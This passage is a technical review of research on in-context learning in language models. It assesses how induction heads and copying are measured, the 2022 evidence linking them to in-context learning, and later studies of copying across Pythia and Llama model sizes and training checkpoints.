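$$\text{TLD} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

If the loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, the difference is 0.4. Since loss is a negative logarithm, the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50, on a geometric average.

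The sign differs between papers. Olsson and colleagues, who introduced the measure as the "in-context learning score", subtract in the opposite order, so the same model would get −0.4 and a lower score is better. Yin and Steinhardt reversed the sign and proposed the more neutral name. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, use the old name with the new sign. They also average the losses over tokens 40 to 60 and 490 to 510, to smooth out oddities at single positions. The choice of 50 and 500 is somewhat arbitrary, but Olsson and colleagues found that other positions led to the same conclusions.

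A more serious problem is that the difference can grow because the early loss got worse. A model with losses of 3.6 and 3.0 has a token-loss difference of 0.6 and scores higher than the model above, although it predicts worse at both positions. Kapl and colleagues found this pattern in a model that runs the same block of layers several times to save parameters. It had a larger early-to-late gain than a standard model but a higher loss throughout the text. Olsson and colleagues noticed that removing most heads other than induction heads also raised in-context learning as they measured it. Their explanation is that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge of language or the context, so a model that loses some of that knowledge has more to gain from the context. Anyone who reports the difference should therefore also report both losses.

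### Learning from worked examples

Few-shot accuracy tests more directly whether a model has learned a task. In the standard format of Todd and colleagues, each worked example has a line beginning "Q:" and a line beginning "A:", and the prompt ends with a new question and an empty "A:". The model is correct if its most probable next token matches the first token of the answer. Yin and Steinhardt evaluate 19 tasks this way, with ten examples per prompt and 100 prompts per task. With 100 prompts, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences on a single task mean little until they are averaged over many tasks.

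The score needs a baseline. On a task where half the correct answers are "positive", a model with 63% accuracy does only 13 points better than always answering "positive" would. The same score on capitals would be impressive, since no city is the answer more than once. Todd and colleagues compare the model's accuracy on each task with that of always giving the most common answer or, when the model has to pick from a list, of choosing at random.

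A model can score above the baseline without having learned the relation from the examples. Todd and colleagues took questions from six tasks, using only questions that GPT-J had answered correctly after ten proper examples, and then shuffled the answers among the examples so that they no longer matched. GPT-J still got 39.1% of these questions right, against 5.5% with no examples at all. Mismatched pairs still show what sort of answer belongs after "A:", and sometimes the model needs only that to answer correctly.

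How much a model can gain by repeating answers from the examples depends on how many possible answers there are. Suppose a task has four equally common answers and the prompt contains five examples. The correct answer appears in at least one example with probability $1 - (3/4)^5$, or 76%. A model that just repeats the answer of a randomly chosen example is right 25% of the time, even if it hasn't learned the task. One of the tasks in the collection, naming the instrument a musician plays, has only four possible answers.

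The target-excluded evaluation of Şahin and colleagues draws the examples only from cases with a different answer, so a model that repeats an example's answer at random scores zero, while one that has learned the relation can still succeed. The change makes little difference where answers rarely recur. On capitals, their ordinarily trained model scored 29.6% in the standard version and 30.7% with the target excluded. On sentiment, its score fell from 64.6% to 2.7%.

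Not all of that fall should be attributed to copying. Sentiment has only two answers, so if the right one is "negative", excluding it means that all five examples must be labelled "positive". A careful reader might well conclude that the task is to write "positive" every time. The prompt is therefore misleading, and a low score does not distinguish a model that copies from one that draws a sensible inference. The method is most informative for tasks with many possible answers, some of which recur.

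### How the two measures can come apart

Repeated passages in ordinary text can make the two measures give very different results. Suppose that 10% of tokens at position 50 continue a passage repeated from earlier in the text, and 40% do at position 500. A model that cannot copy has a loss of 3.0 at position 50 and 2.8 at position 500, on both repeated and new tokens. It gets 20% of capitals right after a few examples. The model then learns to copy, which lowers its loss on repeated tokens to 1.0 but leaves its loss on new tokens and its accuracy on capitals unchanged.

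| | Before it can copy | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at token 50 | 3.00 | 2.80 |
| Loss at token 500 | 2.80 | 2.08 |
| Token-loss difference | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| The same, on new tokens only | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Few-shot accuracy on capitals | 20% | 20% |

The token-loss difference has more than tripled, but the model is no better at naming capitals.

Few-shot accuracy can also rise with almost no change in the token-loss difference. Suppose the model becomes much better at inferring relations from examples, and one token in a thousand at position 500 requires this. If the loss on those tokens falls by 3, the average loss at that position falls by only 0.003, but few-shot accuracy could rise from 20% to 80%. Kapl and colleagues therefore treat the two measures as related but distinct and report both. This is consistent with Yin and Steinhardt's ablations, which affected the two measures differently.

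Şahin and colleagues propose a version of the token-loss difference that corresponds to the fourth row of the table. It uses only texts in which copying would predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th. A stricter version also excludes near-copies, such as "National" with and without a space before it. Neither version would show a gain in the made-up case. But a model can get better at predicting new words later in a text by picking up the subject or the writer's style, so a gain on either version would not show that it had learned a task.

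## The 2022 case that induction heads produce most in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning, in the sense of falling loss. They gave six arguments, drawing on 34 models and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads, and called their evidence "preliminary and indirect". Many later experiments were attempts to check or overturn this proposal.

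An ordinary induction head predicts B after A because B followed A earlier in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues suggested that large models also contain a fuzzy version, which predicts B after A because something similar to B followed something similar to A. For example, A and the earlier item similar to it might be the same word in different languages. Without this extension, the claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning would probably not cover tasks whose answers are not in the prompt.

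Their small models had one to six layers, some with feedforward networks and some with only attention heads. Their full-scale models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. (One sentence in the paper gives 12 billion for the largest, but the table of models gives 13.) They trained each model once.

### A sudden change early in training

The first argument is that induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves. Olsson and colleagues measured the token-loss difference and the heads' prefix-matching scores at successive training checkpoints. In every model with more than one layer, both rose abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, a transition that Olsson and colleagues called a phase change. The token-loss difference went from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. (A nat is the unit of loss when using natural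 logarithms.) One-layer models never formed induction heads, and their token-loss difference never rose much.

The phase change is also visible in the training loss. The loss normally falls more and more slowly, but during the window it fell faster for a while, leaving a small bump in the curve. The training loss is an average over so many kinds of prediction that learning arithmetic, for example, would barely change it, so a visible bump means that the model improved on a large share of tokens at once. Learning to copy would do that, because ordinary text often repeats itself.

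Olsson and colleagues compared a model's losses before and after the window on the opening of the first Harry Potter book to see which predictions had changed. Most of the changes involved repetition. The model became much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs". This mistake is better evidence of copying than the improvement is, since learning more English would not explain why the model gave "Potter" a lower probability there. However, this is only one passage, which Olsson and colleagues offered as an illustration.

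"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also acknowledges that the timing does not establish that induction heads caused the rise in the token-loss difference, since the two could have a common cause. The phase change may be when a model learns to combine heads in different layers. Induction heads require this, but so might other mechanisms that make later tokens easier to predict. All of them would then appear together, even if induction heads contributed only a small part of the improvement.

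The timing is imprecise for the full-scale models. Olsson and colleagues saved a checkpoint of each small model about every 50 million tokens, but they saved the full-scale models only when the number of training steps had doubled. One of those checkpoints came at 2.15 billion tokens, and in the four smaller full-scale models the next came at about 4.3 billion. Any two abilities that developed between those points would appear to have developed together. The 34 models are also not fully independent, because all models trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order. However, a second set of small models, trained only on books, showed the same pattern.

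Olsson and colleagues reported that no scheduled change in the training settings coincided with the window. This is not quite true of the small models, because their learning rate rose until 1.5 billion tokens and their phase change came at about 1 to 3 billion. The schedule is still an unlikely explanation, since the one-layer models followed it too and had no phase change.

More than 75% of the final token-loss difference arose during the transition window, and Olsson and colleagues noted that one might naively attribute that share to induction heads. They considered the case stronger for the transition than for the end of training, because other mechanisms could later take over from induction heads without changing the total.

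### Smeared keys

The second argument rests on an intervention. Since an induction head normally relies on an earlier head for information about the previous token, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to provide this information directly. In their "smeared key" models, each head blends the key at position $j$ with the key at the position before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

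Here $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns during training, and $\sigma$ converts it to a proportion between 0 and 1. If the proportion is close to 0, the key at each position describes the previous token. In the sequence A B C D A, the key at position 2 then describes A, so a query for A matches it. The change affects only the keys, so the value at position 2 still describes B. The head can therefore copy B, and the model needs only one layer for this process, which would otherwise take two.

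If induction heads are the main source of the improvement, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it earlier. If induction heads are one source among several, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The results matched the first prediction. A one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change, unlike an ordinary one-layer model, and a two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than an ordinary two-layer model. Olsson and colleagues wrote that the effect held for "two-layer and larger" models but presented results only for one and two layers.

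This is better evidence than timing alone. It also counts against the common cause suggested above, at least for one-layer models, which have no separate layers to combine. But smeared keys also make it easier for heads to do other things. For example, a head could learn to attend to "York" only when "New" comes before it, and use that to predict words associated with New York in training. The intervention therefore affects induction heads along with anything else that depends on knowing the previous token. Olsson and colleagues concluded only that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large increase in in-context learning. They rated the evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones.

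*KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) later tested a similar change at a much larger scale, letting each head blend its keys and values with those of the previous position. One such layer learned an artificial induction task perfectly and much faster than a standard two-layer model, while a standard one-layer model struggled. The change did not help models memorize fixed sequences of three tokens, so the benefit seems fairly specific to matching and copying. Xu and colleagues then trained language models with up to 19 billion parameters and reported better performance or faster learning, so easier induction seems to remain useful in large models. However, these gains in language modelling do not measure what share of in-context learning comes from induction.

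### Removing heads from small models

Olsson and colleagues considered ablation their strongest evidence. They ran a model normally and recorded where every head attended. Then they ran it again with one head's output set to zero, forcing the other heads to attend where they had before. This removes the information the head passes on but keeps its influence on where later heads attend. For example, if a previous-token head is removed this way, the induction heads that depend on it still attend to the right tokens. They did this one head at a time at every checkpoint of the small models, and measured the loss on 10,000 texts each time.

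Induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference in the attention-only models from the start of the phase change to the end of training. The method suits these models well because their output, apart from a rescaling, is a sum of one term for each head and one term that depends only on the current token. That last term cannot use earlier context, so any in-context learning must come from the heads. Removing an induction head also tended to reverse the changes in loss on individual tokens that the phase change had brought.

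Feedforward networks make the results harder to interpret. Removing a head can disrupt a network that has adjusted to the head's usual output, even if the head does nothing important. If a network can use either of two heads, removing them one at a time would make both look unimportant. For these reasons, Olsson and colleagues regarded the ablations as only suggestive of the main mechanism in models with feedforward networks. They also found exceptions they could not explain. In the six-layer model with feedforward networks, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the token-loss difference. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing a head that was not an induction head looked much like reversing the phase change.

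Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in the full-scale models, because the compute required grows faster than model size. A larger model has more heads to remove, and each run takes longer. The causal evidence therefore covers only models with up to six layers. This evidence also bears mainly on the working reading of "explains". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also points out that it does not establish the developmental reading. Olsson and colleagues ablated heads at every checkpoint, which extends the finding over time but does not remove this limitation.

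### Heads that match meanings and categories

The fourth argument is the only one about specific tasks. In the 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues chose three heads that met the definition of an induction head on random tokens and looked at what each did with other text.

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
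| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

When the Harry Potter passage repeats a name, a phrase such as "a small son", or a whole sentence, the literal copying head attends to the earlier occurrence and predicts the same continuation.

For the translation head, the prompt contained the sentence "This is the largest temple that I've ever seen" in English, then French, then German. As the model read a translation, the head matched prefixes by meaning instead of by identical words. It attended to the word in an earlier version whose translation would come next, jumping back and forth where the word order differed.

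The head's output is less convincing. A copying score of 0.20 means only about 60% of the increase it produces goes to the token it attends to. In the translation prompt, the head directly raised the score of the correct word on the whole, but not always. Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers process its output further. If so, the head finds the word to translate, and some of the translating happens in those layers.

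They tested the pattern-matching head on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". The number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit, which gave four categories. At the colon, where the model has to predict the number, the head gave about 65% of its attention to the correct places in earlier lines. If it had ignored the categories and attended equally to every line, the figure would have been around 25%. After "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", although the latter shares a word with the question. (The paper's table places this head in layer 8 and its text in layer 26.)

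At least one induction head can therefore match by category, which literal prefix matching could not do. But every number it had to predict was already in the prompt, so the task was extractive. Finding the right example to copy from is a different ability from supplying an answer that isn't in the prompt, such as the capital of Egypt. The translation head's task is closer to abstractive, and that head has the lowest copying score of the three.

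Three selected heads also cannot show how common such heads are, and Olsson and colleagues did not remove them to test whether translation or classification got worse. They therefore rated this argument as showing only plausibility. They also found that matching and copying do not always occur together. A few heads in their full-scale models with more than 16 layers matched prefixes well but made the attended token less likely.

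### How literal matching could become fuzzy matching

The fifth argument is based on how induction heads work. Matching and copying amount to a form of nearest-neighbour prediction, and such methods generally improve with more examples to search. A model with induction heads should therefore predict better as the context grows. This reasoning is sound, but it shows only that induction heads contribute some in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues thought they could conclude more about two-layer attention-only models, because the only rival explanation they knew of was heads that copy tokens without matching a prefix. One-layer models also have those heads, but their token-loss difference stays low.

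The mechanism could extend to fuzzy matching because attention compares vectors, which can represent a word's meaning as well as its identity. Suppose that a match in meaning adds 4 to an attention score and a match in exact form adds another 2. When the model reads the German "größte", a position that follows "largest" scores 4 and one that follows an unrelated word scores 0, so the head would attend to "temple", which came after "largest". Later layers could turn this into "Tempel". On repeated random tokens, the same head would give an exact match a score of 6 and so pass the test for an induction head. Literal copying would then be a special case of a more general procedure. Olsson and colleagues also considered the possibility that a head copies literally when it reads the tokens directly and matches more abstractly when it reads what earlier layers have added.

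There was some evidence that induction heads go beyond exact matching even in very small models. In a comment published with the work of Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described tests on two-layer attention-only models. His group replaced a head's attention with an idealized pattern and measured how much of the damage from removing the head this prevented. For previous-token heads, perfect attention to the previous token prevented 99% of the damage. For induction heads, attending only to exact one-token matches, or to the first token, prevented about 65%. Adding two-token matches raised this to about 75%, leaving about a quarter of the induction heads' contribution unexplained. Fuzzy matching may account for some of the rest, since Scherlis also reported that the heads' outputs treated tokens with similar meanings as partly interchangeable.

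Nobody had worked out from the weights how an induction head operates in a model with feedforward networks, so the argument was speculative for these models, where it mattered most. *some common confusion about induction heads*, a forum post by a former Redwood researcher, points out that the term has two definitions. One describes a mechanism, which researchers had established only in toy models, and the other describes a behaviour on repeated random tokens. A head in a large model can show the behaviour without using the mechanism.

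GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, is probably an example. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that one of its earlier heads finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and that the induction head then moves that position forward by one and attends there. This reaches the same token by a different route, so reasoning about how the usual mechanism might generalize does not automatically apply. The forum post also reports heads in the smallest GPT-2 that depend heavily on context but score low as induction heads. Its author did not know what these heads were doing, but they show that induction heads are not the only components that use the prompt.

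### From small models to large ones

In their sixth argument, Olsson and colleagues extrapolated from small models to large ones. All their models with more than one layer went through a phase change, formed induction heads and ended with a similar token-loss difference. The researchers also recorded each checkpoint's losses on the same 10,000 tokens and reduced these lists to two dimensions. Small and large models followed similar paths, which turned sharply at the phase change. The researchers asked at what size the mechanism would have changed if it were different in large models, and why none of their measurements showed the change.

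Other combinations of heads could contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads above a certain model size, and the measurements might not detect the change. A two-layer model in this study has 24 heads and the 40-layer model has 1,600, which leaves much more room for such combinations. If they also form during the phase change, the curves would look much the same. Olsson and colleagues considered this the most compelling alternative and rated their own extrapolation to larger models as an argument from analogy.

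"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" grades the evidence that induction heads contribute some in-context learning separately from the evidence that they contribute most of it. For small attention-only models, it rates the evidence for both claims as strong and causal. For small models with feedforward networks, it rates the evidence as strong and causal for "some", but medium and causal for "most". For large models, it rates the evidence for both claims as medium, with correlational and mechanistic evidence for "some" and only correlational evidence for "most". The medium rating for "most" in large models may be generous, since it rests mostly on widely spaced checkpoints and an analogy with small models.

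### What the token-loss difference leaves out

Apart from the three selected heads, the whole case measures in-context learning by the token-loss difference. After the phase change, the difference was about 0.4 nats in models of all sizes, from two layers to 13 billion parameters. But in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, average performance over 42 benchmarks rose faster with model size when models were given examples than when they weren't. The token-loss difference does not reflect this larger gain from examples in larger models.

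Olsson and colleagues found the constant figure odd and first checked whether their choice of token positions had caused it. When they compared the last token of the context, number 8,192, with various earlier ones, the result was nearly the same for every model size. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. After that, the loss falls by a similar amount in all models. Olsson and colleagues took the idea of measuring loss by position from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which had also found that larger models improve more quickly at early tokens.

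They answered that the same reduction in loss is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting point. Suppose a small model's loss falls from 3.5 to 3.1 nats and a large model's from 2.4 to 2.0. The large model has already made the easy improvements, so its 0.4-nat reduction may require more sophisticated use of the context. On this view, the constant figure was "strange" rather than "shocking". They still could not explain why the large model's greater ability and the greater difficulty cancel out so neatly.

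The answer is reasonable, but it weakens the link between the measure and few-shot learning. If models with the same token-loss difference can differ greatly in what they do with context, then explaining the loss difference does not explain their other abilities. The measure may also begin too late. An example such as "Greece: Athens," takes about four tokens, so a prompt with ten examples and a new question would end before token 50. If large models are better at learning from such a short prompt, that skill will tend to lower their loss at both token 50 and token 500, and subtracting one loss from the other will remove most of the effect.

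Later results suggest that the sudden rise was mainly the onset of copying. When Şahin and colleagues measured the token-loss difference only on tokens that copying could not predict, their ordinarily trained model showed no sudden improvement. This makes the coincidence in the first argument much less surprising, because prefix-matching scores would measure the same new skill in the heads that the token-loss difference measures in the predictions.

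Yin and Steinhardt report that few-shot accuracy begins to rise at about the time induction heads appear but keeps rising long afterwards. They also found that it depends more on function-vector heads than on induction heads, and more recent ablations by Kapl and colleagues support this. Şahin and colleagues trained models that learned abstractive tasks without going through the phase change.

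## How copying changes with model size and training, and what it predicts

Olsson and colleagues tracked heads and losses through training but did not test how reliably each model could complete a repeated string. Niu and colleagues tested this in ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and four of Meta's Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion. They wanted to know whether in-context learning is mostly recall of training text, as some researchers had argued, or a general procedure that works on whatever the prompt contains.

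### Plain copying and harder tests

The plain test uses random strings like the one with "node". When the repeated prefix was ten tokens long and ten unrelated tokens came before the repeat, Pythia models with up to 70 million parameters almost always failed. The 160-million-parameter model was right about half the time, and every larger model scored above 98%. Because the strings are random, recall of training text cannot explain these scores.

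The table compares this test with four harder ones. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Ten-token prefix | One-token prefix | Ten-token insertions | Second of four items | Last of four items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 4.8 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pythia 160M | 51.8 | 7.8 | 8.7 | 2.8 | 16.2 |
| Pythia 410M | 99.3 | 69.4 | 45.2 | 12.8 | 62.6 |
| Pythia 1B | 98.6 | 73.7 | 55.6 | 15.7 | 78.0 |
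| Pythia 2.8B | 99.7 | 53.6 | 76.1 | 18.4 | 89.3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 99.8 | 80.4 | 58.9 | 24.2 | 84.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 99.9 | 82.2 | 70.7 | 22.4 | 90.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 92.0 | 93.7 | 40.0 | 99.1 |

Models did much worse when only one token of the prefix repeated, although this is the textbook case for an induction head. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B was right only 40% of the time with a one-token prefix but made no mistakes with a ten-token prefix. A model that answers wrong may still have found the match, because one repeated token in a random string is weak evidence that the next token will repeat too.

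The next test inserts random tokens after the shared prefix, P. The first occurrence of the pattern is P U X T and the second is P V X, where U and V are different insertions, X is a single shared token and T is the answer. Because X comes just before the answer both times, a head that matches only the latest token could still succeed. With five-token insertions, the 410-million-parameter model scored 65% and the 12-billion-parameter model 84%, close to their scores with a one-token prefix. For these two models, the insertions seem to have removed most of the benefit of a longer match.

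Other models did use the tokens before the insertion. The 2.8-billion-parameter model scored 87% with five-token insertions but only 54% with a one-token prefix. With ten-token insertions, lengthening P from 5 to 20 tokens raised the 1-billion model's accuracy from 48% to 71%, but made almost no difference in the 12-billion model. Accuracy did not rise steadily with model size. It fell from 76% in the 2.8-billion model to 59% in the 6.9-billion model, then recovered only partly in the 12-billion model.

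The last two columns come from a test of picking an item by its position. Each worked example is a list of random tokens, an arrow, and the item from one fixed position in the list. The model must then pick the item at that position from a new list. The answer is always in the prompt, but literal matching cannot find it because the tokens in the new list have not appeared before. With lists of four, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model was right 78% of the time on the first item, 22% on the second, 30% on the third and 90% on the last, where choosing at random would give 25%. With lists of 20, it was right 5% of the time on the eleventh item, which is also the chance rate.

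The last item is probably easy because it comes just before the arrow, whereas a middle item requires the model to keep track of position. A model can therefore copy almost perfectly and still fail to learn a rule as simple as "take the second item".

In a final test on random tokens, which resembles classification, each label goes with a particular token, and the model has to give the label for the token that appears in a new string. With two such tokens and nothing else in the strings, this is nearly plain copying, and the 12-billion-parameter model scored 99%. When Niu and colleagues added ten distracting tokens, its accuracy fell to 67%; random guessing would give 50%. The 410-million-parameter model scored 66%, so a roughly thirtyfold increase in size hardly helped.

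### Rare tokens and the idea of a symbolic rule

Models copy tokens less accurately further down the vocabulary list, where tokens tend to be rarer. Niu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.76 between accuracy and position in the list for the 12-billion-parameter model, and a clearly negative correlation at every other size. This counts against copying being a rule like one in a computer program, which would work equally well for every token. The researchers concluded that copying is a general ability that still depends on the statistics of the training data, rather than recall of training text or a fully symbolic rule.

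However, position in the list is only a rough guide to frequency. Even tokens from the start of the list were harder to copy than common whole words, so something besides frequency must have affected the results. One possibility is that the list contains word fragments and other odd strings, which may be harder to copy regardless of frequency.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) controlled for this more carefully in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Three of the four authors also worked on the earlier study. They counted how often each token occurs in Pythia's training text, kept only lowercase whole words, and sorted them into four frequency bands with the same mix of word lengths. All four models between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters scored at least 92.9% in every band. Frequency had a statistically significant effect only in the 70-million-parameter model, which scored 30% on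 the rarest band and 67% on the most common.

For ordinary words, the frequency effect nearly disappears once a model can copy well. Frequency may still matter for extremely rare words, since the main comparison excluded the rarest band, which had only 97 suitable words left.

The new figures for small models also differ from those in the earlier study. On almost the same test, with a five-token prefix and ten unrelated tokens, that study found 49% accuracy at 160 million parameters and 6% at 70 million. The choice of tokens may explain much of this difference. The version of the model could also matter, because Bayat Makou and colleagues noticed that Pythia models trained on text with duplicates removed were worse at copying. The size at which copying becomes reliable therefore depends on the test and the training text.

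They mainly wanted to know whether models copy rare and common words differently. In each of five models, they searched for circuits, small sets of connections between heads and feedforward networks that are enough to do the task. The search replaces what a connection carries with what it would have carried on a prompt without the repetition, and deletes the connection if the model's output barely changes. They ran the search three times for each of the four bands and three times for a mixed sample of words, which gave 75 circuits across the five models.

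Circuits for different bands differed only slightly more than circuits from repeated searches within one band. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, only 15% of all the connections found appeared in all five conditions, but even two circuits from the same band shared only 38.5% of their combined connections on average, compared with 36.6% for two from different bands.

A better test is to measure what the connections do. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the universal core, the connections that appeared in every condition, and added those found for only one band. The added connections helped other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own, depending on the model, which suggests that they were not very specific to that band. Connections shared by most conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. The links between previous-token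 heads and induction heads were mostly in the universal core.

To check that the method can detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The method found different circuits for the two rules. One result does fit the idea of separate mechanisms. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on common ones, but circuits found on common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were slightly larger, which may explain the gap, and the pattern did not appear in a grammar task. The method cannot detect differences inside a single component.

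A single mechanism can still work less well for some tokens. An induction head finds a match by comparing the vectors that the model has learned for each token. Training adjusts a rare token's vector less often, so the token may match itself less strongly. This would explain the unevenness that Niu and colleagues found, with no need for a second mechanism or memorized strings. Copying appears to be one procedure that models apply to rare and common words alike, though Niu and colleagues are right that it is not a rule in the programmer's sense.

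### When copying appears in training

The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model learned to copy between training steps 512 and 1,000, or roughly 1.1 to 2.1 billion tokens into training. At step 512 it was right less than 1% of the time even on the most common tokens. By step 1,000 it could copy common tokens fairly well but was much worse on rare ones. This gap narrowed over the next few thousand steps and levelled off around step 20,000 without disappearing. The probability of the right token also jumped between steps 512 and 1,000, so the suddenness does not come only from counting answers as right or wrong. But Pythia has no checkpoints between those two steps, so the rise could have been more gradual over those billion tokens.

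The timing is slightly earlier than that of the 2022 phase change, but Niu and colleagues think it is probably the same event. In *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak found a similar time course with a more natural test. In their prompts, Mary reads a list of three unrelated nouns, has a cup of coffee and reads the list again. The loss on the nouns in the second list, relative to the first, began to fall after about 1 billion training tokens. It levelled off at about 4 billion in the larger models, but only at about 20 billion in the two smallest. When the second list contained new nouns, the loss changed by less than 10%, so most of the reduction came from the repetition.

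On this test, even small models did well. The loss fell by about 80% in the models with 14 and 31 million parameters, and by nearly 100% in all larger ones. This measure is more lenient than accuracy. If the loss on a noun falls from 15 bits the first time to 3 bits the second, it has fallen by 80%, but the model still gives the noun a probability of only one in eight and may rank another word first. The story also includes a statement that Mary is reading the list again. Once a noun or two has repeated, the rest become easier to predict. In the 70-million-parameter model, the loss fell by 62% on the first noun and 95% on the last.

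In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that copying improved much later in training on a harder test. They trained a 12-layer model with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens. Each test prompt contained 50 different random sequences, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them, and the model had to reproduce that sequence's last six tokens. The training loss had largely settled after 5 billion tokens, but accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and rose sharply at 15 billion. Lv, Xie and colleagues compared this to grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to succeed on new examples long after it has fitted its training data.

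Some of this sharpness may come from the scoring, which requires all six tokens to be right. If a model gets each token right with a probability of 0.70, independently of the others, it reproduces all six only 12% of the time. At 0.95 per token, it does so 74% of the time. A moderate improvement on single tokens would therefore produce a much larger jump in the whole-sequence score.

The delay matters more for the dispute about in-context learning. In the same model, the token-loss difference stopped growing after about 1.85 billion tokens, long before accuracy rose. Copying in ordinary text is probably much easier than finding one random sequence among 50, so a model could get nearly all the benefit of copying on such text while still improving at harder cases. The token-loss difference can show when copying first becomes useful, but it may not reflect most of the later improvement.

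Lv and colleagues also found that when models learn to copy depends more on the number of weight updates than on the number of tokens read. They trained models with different batch sizes, so each update used a different amount of text. All of them learned to copy after about 38,000 updates, although some had by then read four times as much text as others. Raising the learning rate made copying appear earlier, as did randomly switching off some of the attention during training. Two projects could therefore see copying appear at quite different token counts even if their models learn in the same way.

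### Differences between training runs

Chance also affects when a model learns to copy. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, compared ten training runs with different random starting weights for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Some of the smaller models never learned to complete a repeated sequence of digits, but all ten models at each of 160 and 410 million parameters did. Among the models that learned, the timing varied from run to run, although larger models learned sooner on average.

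To find out what had changed, the researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could do the task and imposed them on the previous checkpoint. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model could apparently already use the right information but hadn't learned where to attend. The main result comes from a single prompt, and digits are a less clean test than random tokens because training text already links 8 with 9. But the heads had developed previous-token and copying patterns, as one would expect if the model was learning to match and copy.

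A curve with only one model per size can mislead, because results vary between runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested whether models can handle longer sequences than they saw in training. Their scores fell into a high group and a low group. Depending on the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, performance could appear to jump at a certain size or to improve smoothly.

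The same thing may have happened in the tests with insertions, where accuracy fell between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Niu and colleagues had one training run of each size, so the drop could be an effect of scale or chance variation between runs. The broad pattern is more reliable, because accuracy on plain copying is above 98% in all six Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters, which a single unlucky run could not produce.

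### Whether better copiers are better in-context learners

If copying skill predicts in-context skill, models that copy better should also gain more from context. Saldaña Ulloa (2026) tested this in *Reading Without a Reader* with eight small models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, comparing the highest prefix-matching score of any head in each model with how much that model gained from context. The rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. The p-value was 0.139, so a correlation this strong could easily arise by chance. With only eight models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

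The comparison would mean little even if the result were significant. All eight prefix-matching scores were between 0.869 and 0.978, so they varied too little to explain much. The result also depends on Pythia 70M, which came last on both measures, and Pythia 160M, which came first on both. Without them, the published figures give a rank correlation of about −0.03. The measure of in-context learning was also a synthetic copying test, so at best the study could have shown that models whose heads have the attention pattern expected for copying are better at copying.

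The score of a model's top-scoring head may also be a poor guide to how much the model relies on that head. Saldaña Ulloa found that the top head in each of the three GPT-2 models scored at least 0.935, but removing it hardly affected copying.

Armeni and colleagues reported much higher correlations. They tested Pythia models at 27 training checkpoints and compared how scores on their list test and on standard benchmarks changed. In the 12-billion-parameter model, list-test scores had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with scores on four of the benchmarks, including science questions and predicting the last word of a story. But the benchmark prompts included no worked examples, so these scores do not measure few-shot learning.

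Two abilities can also correlate highly just because both improve during training. Eleven of the 27 checkpoints come from step 512 or earlier, and the other 16 from step 1,000 or later. Suppose two abilities both jump between those steps and otherwise vary independently. Every early checkpoint then ranks below every late one on both abilities, and the expected rank correlation is about 0.73. Slower improvements shared by both abilities could explain the difference between 0.73 and 0.95.

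Armeni and colleagues have a better argument for a link, which does not depend on the correlations. To choose an answer that appears in its prompt, a model must be able to retrieve it, but retrieval alone is not enough. In one of their examples, Robert wakes at 9am and Samuel at 6am, "so he had less time to get ready for school". To say who "he" is, a model has to work out that 9am is later before it can retrieve "Robert". This argument is convincing for extractive tasks, but it does not apply to naming a capital that the prompt does not contain.

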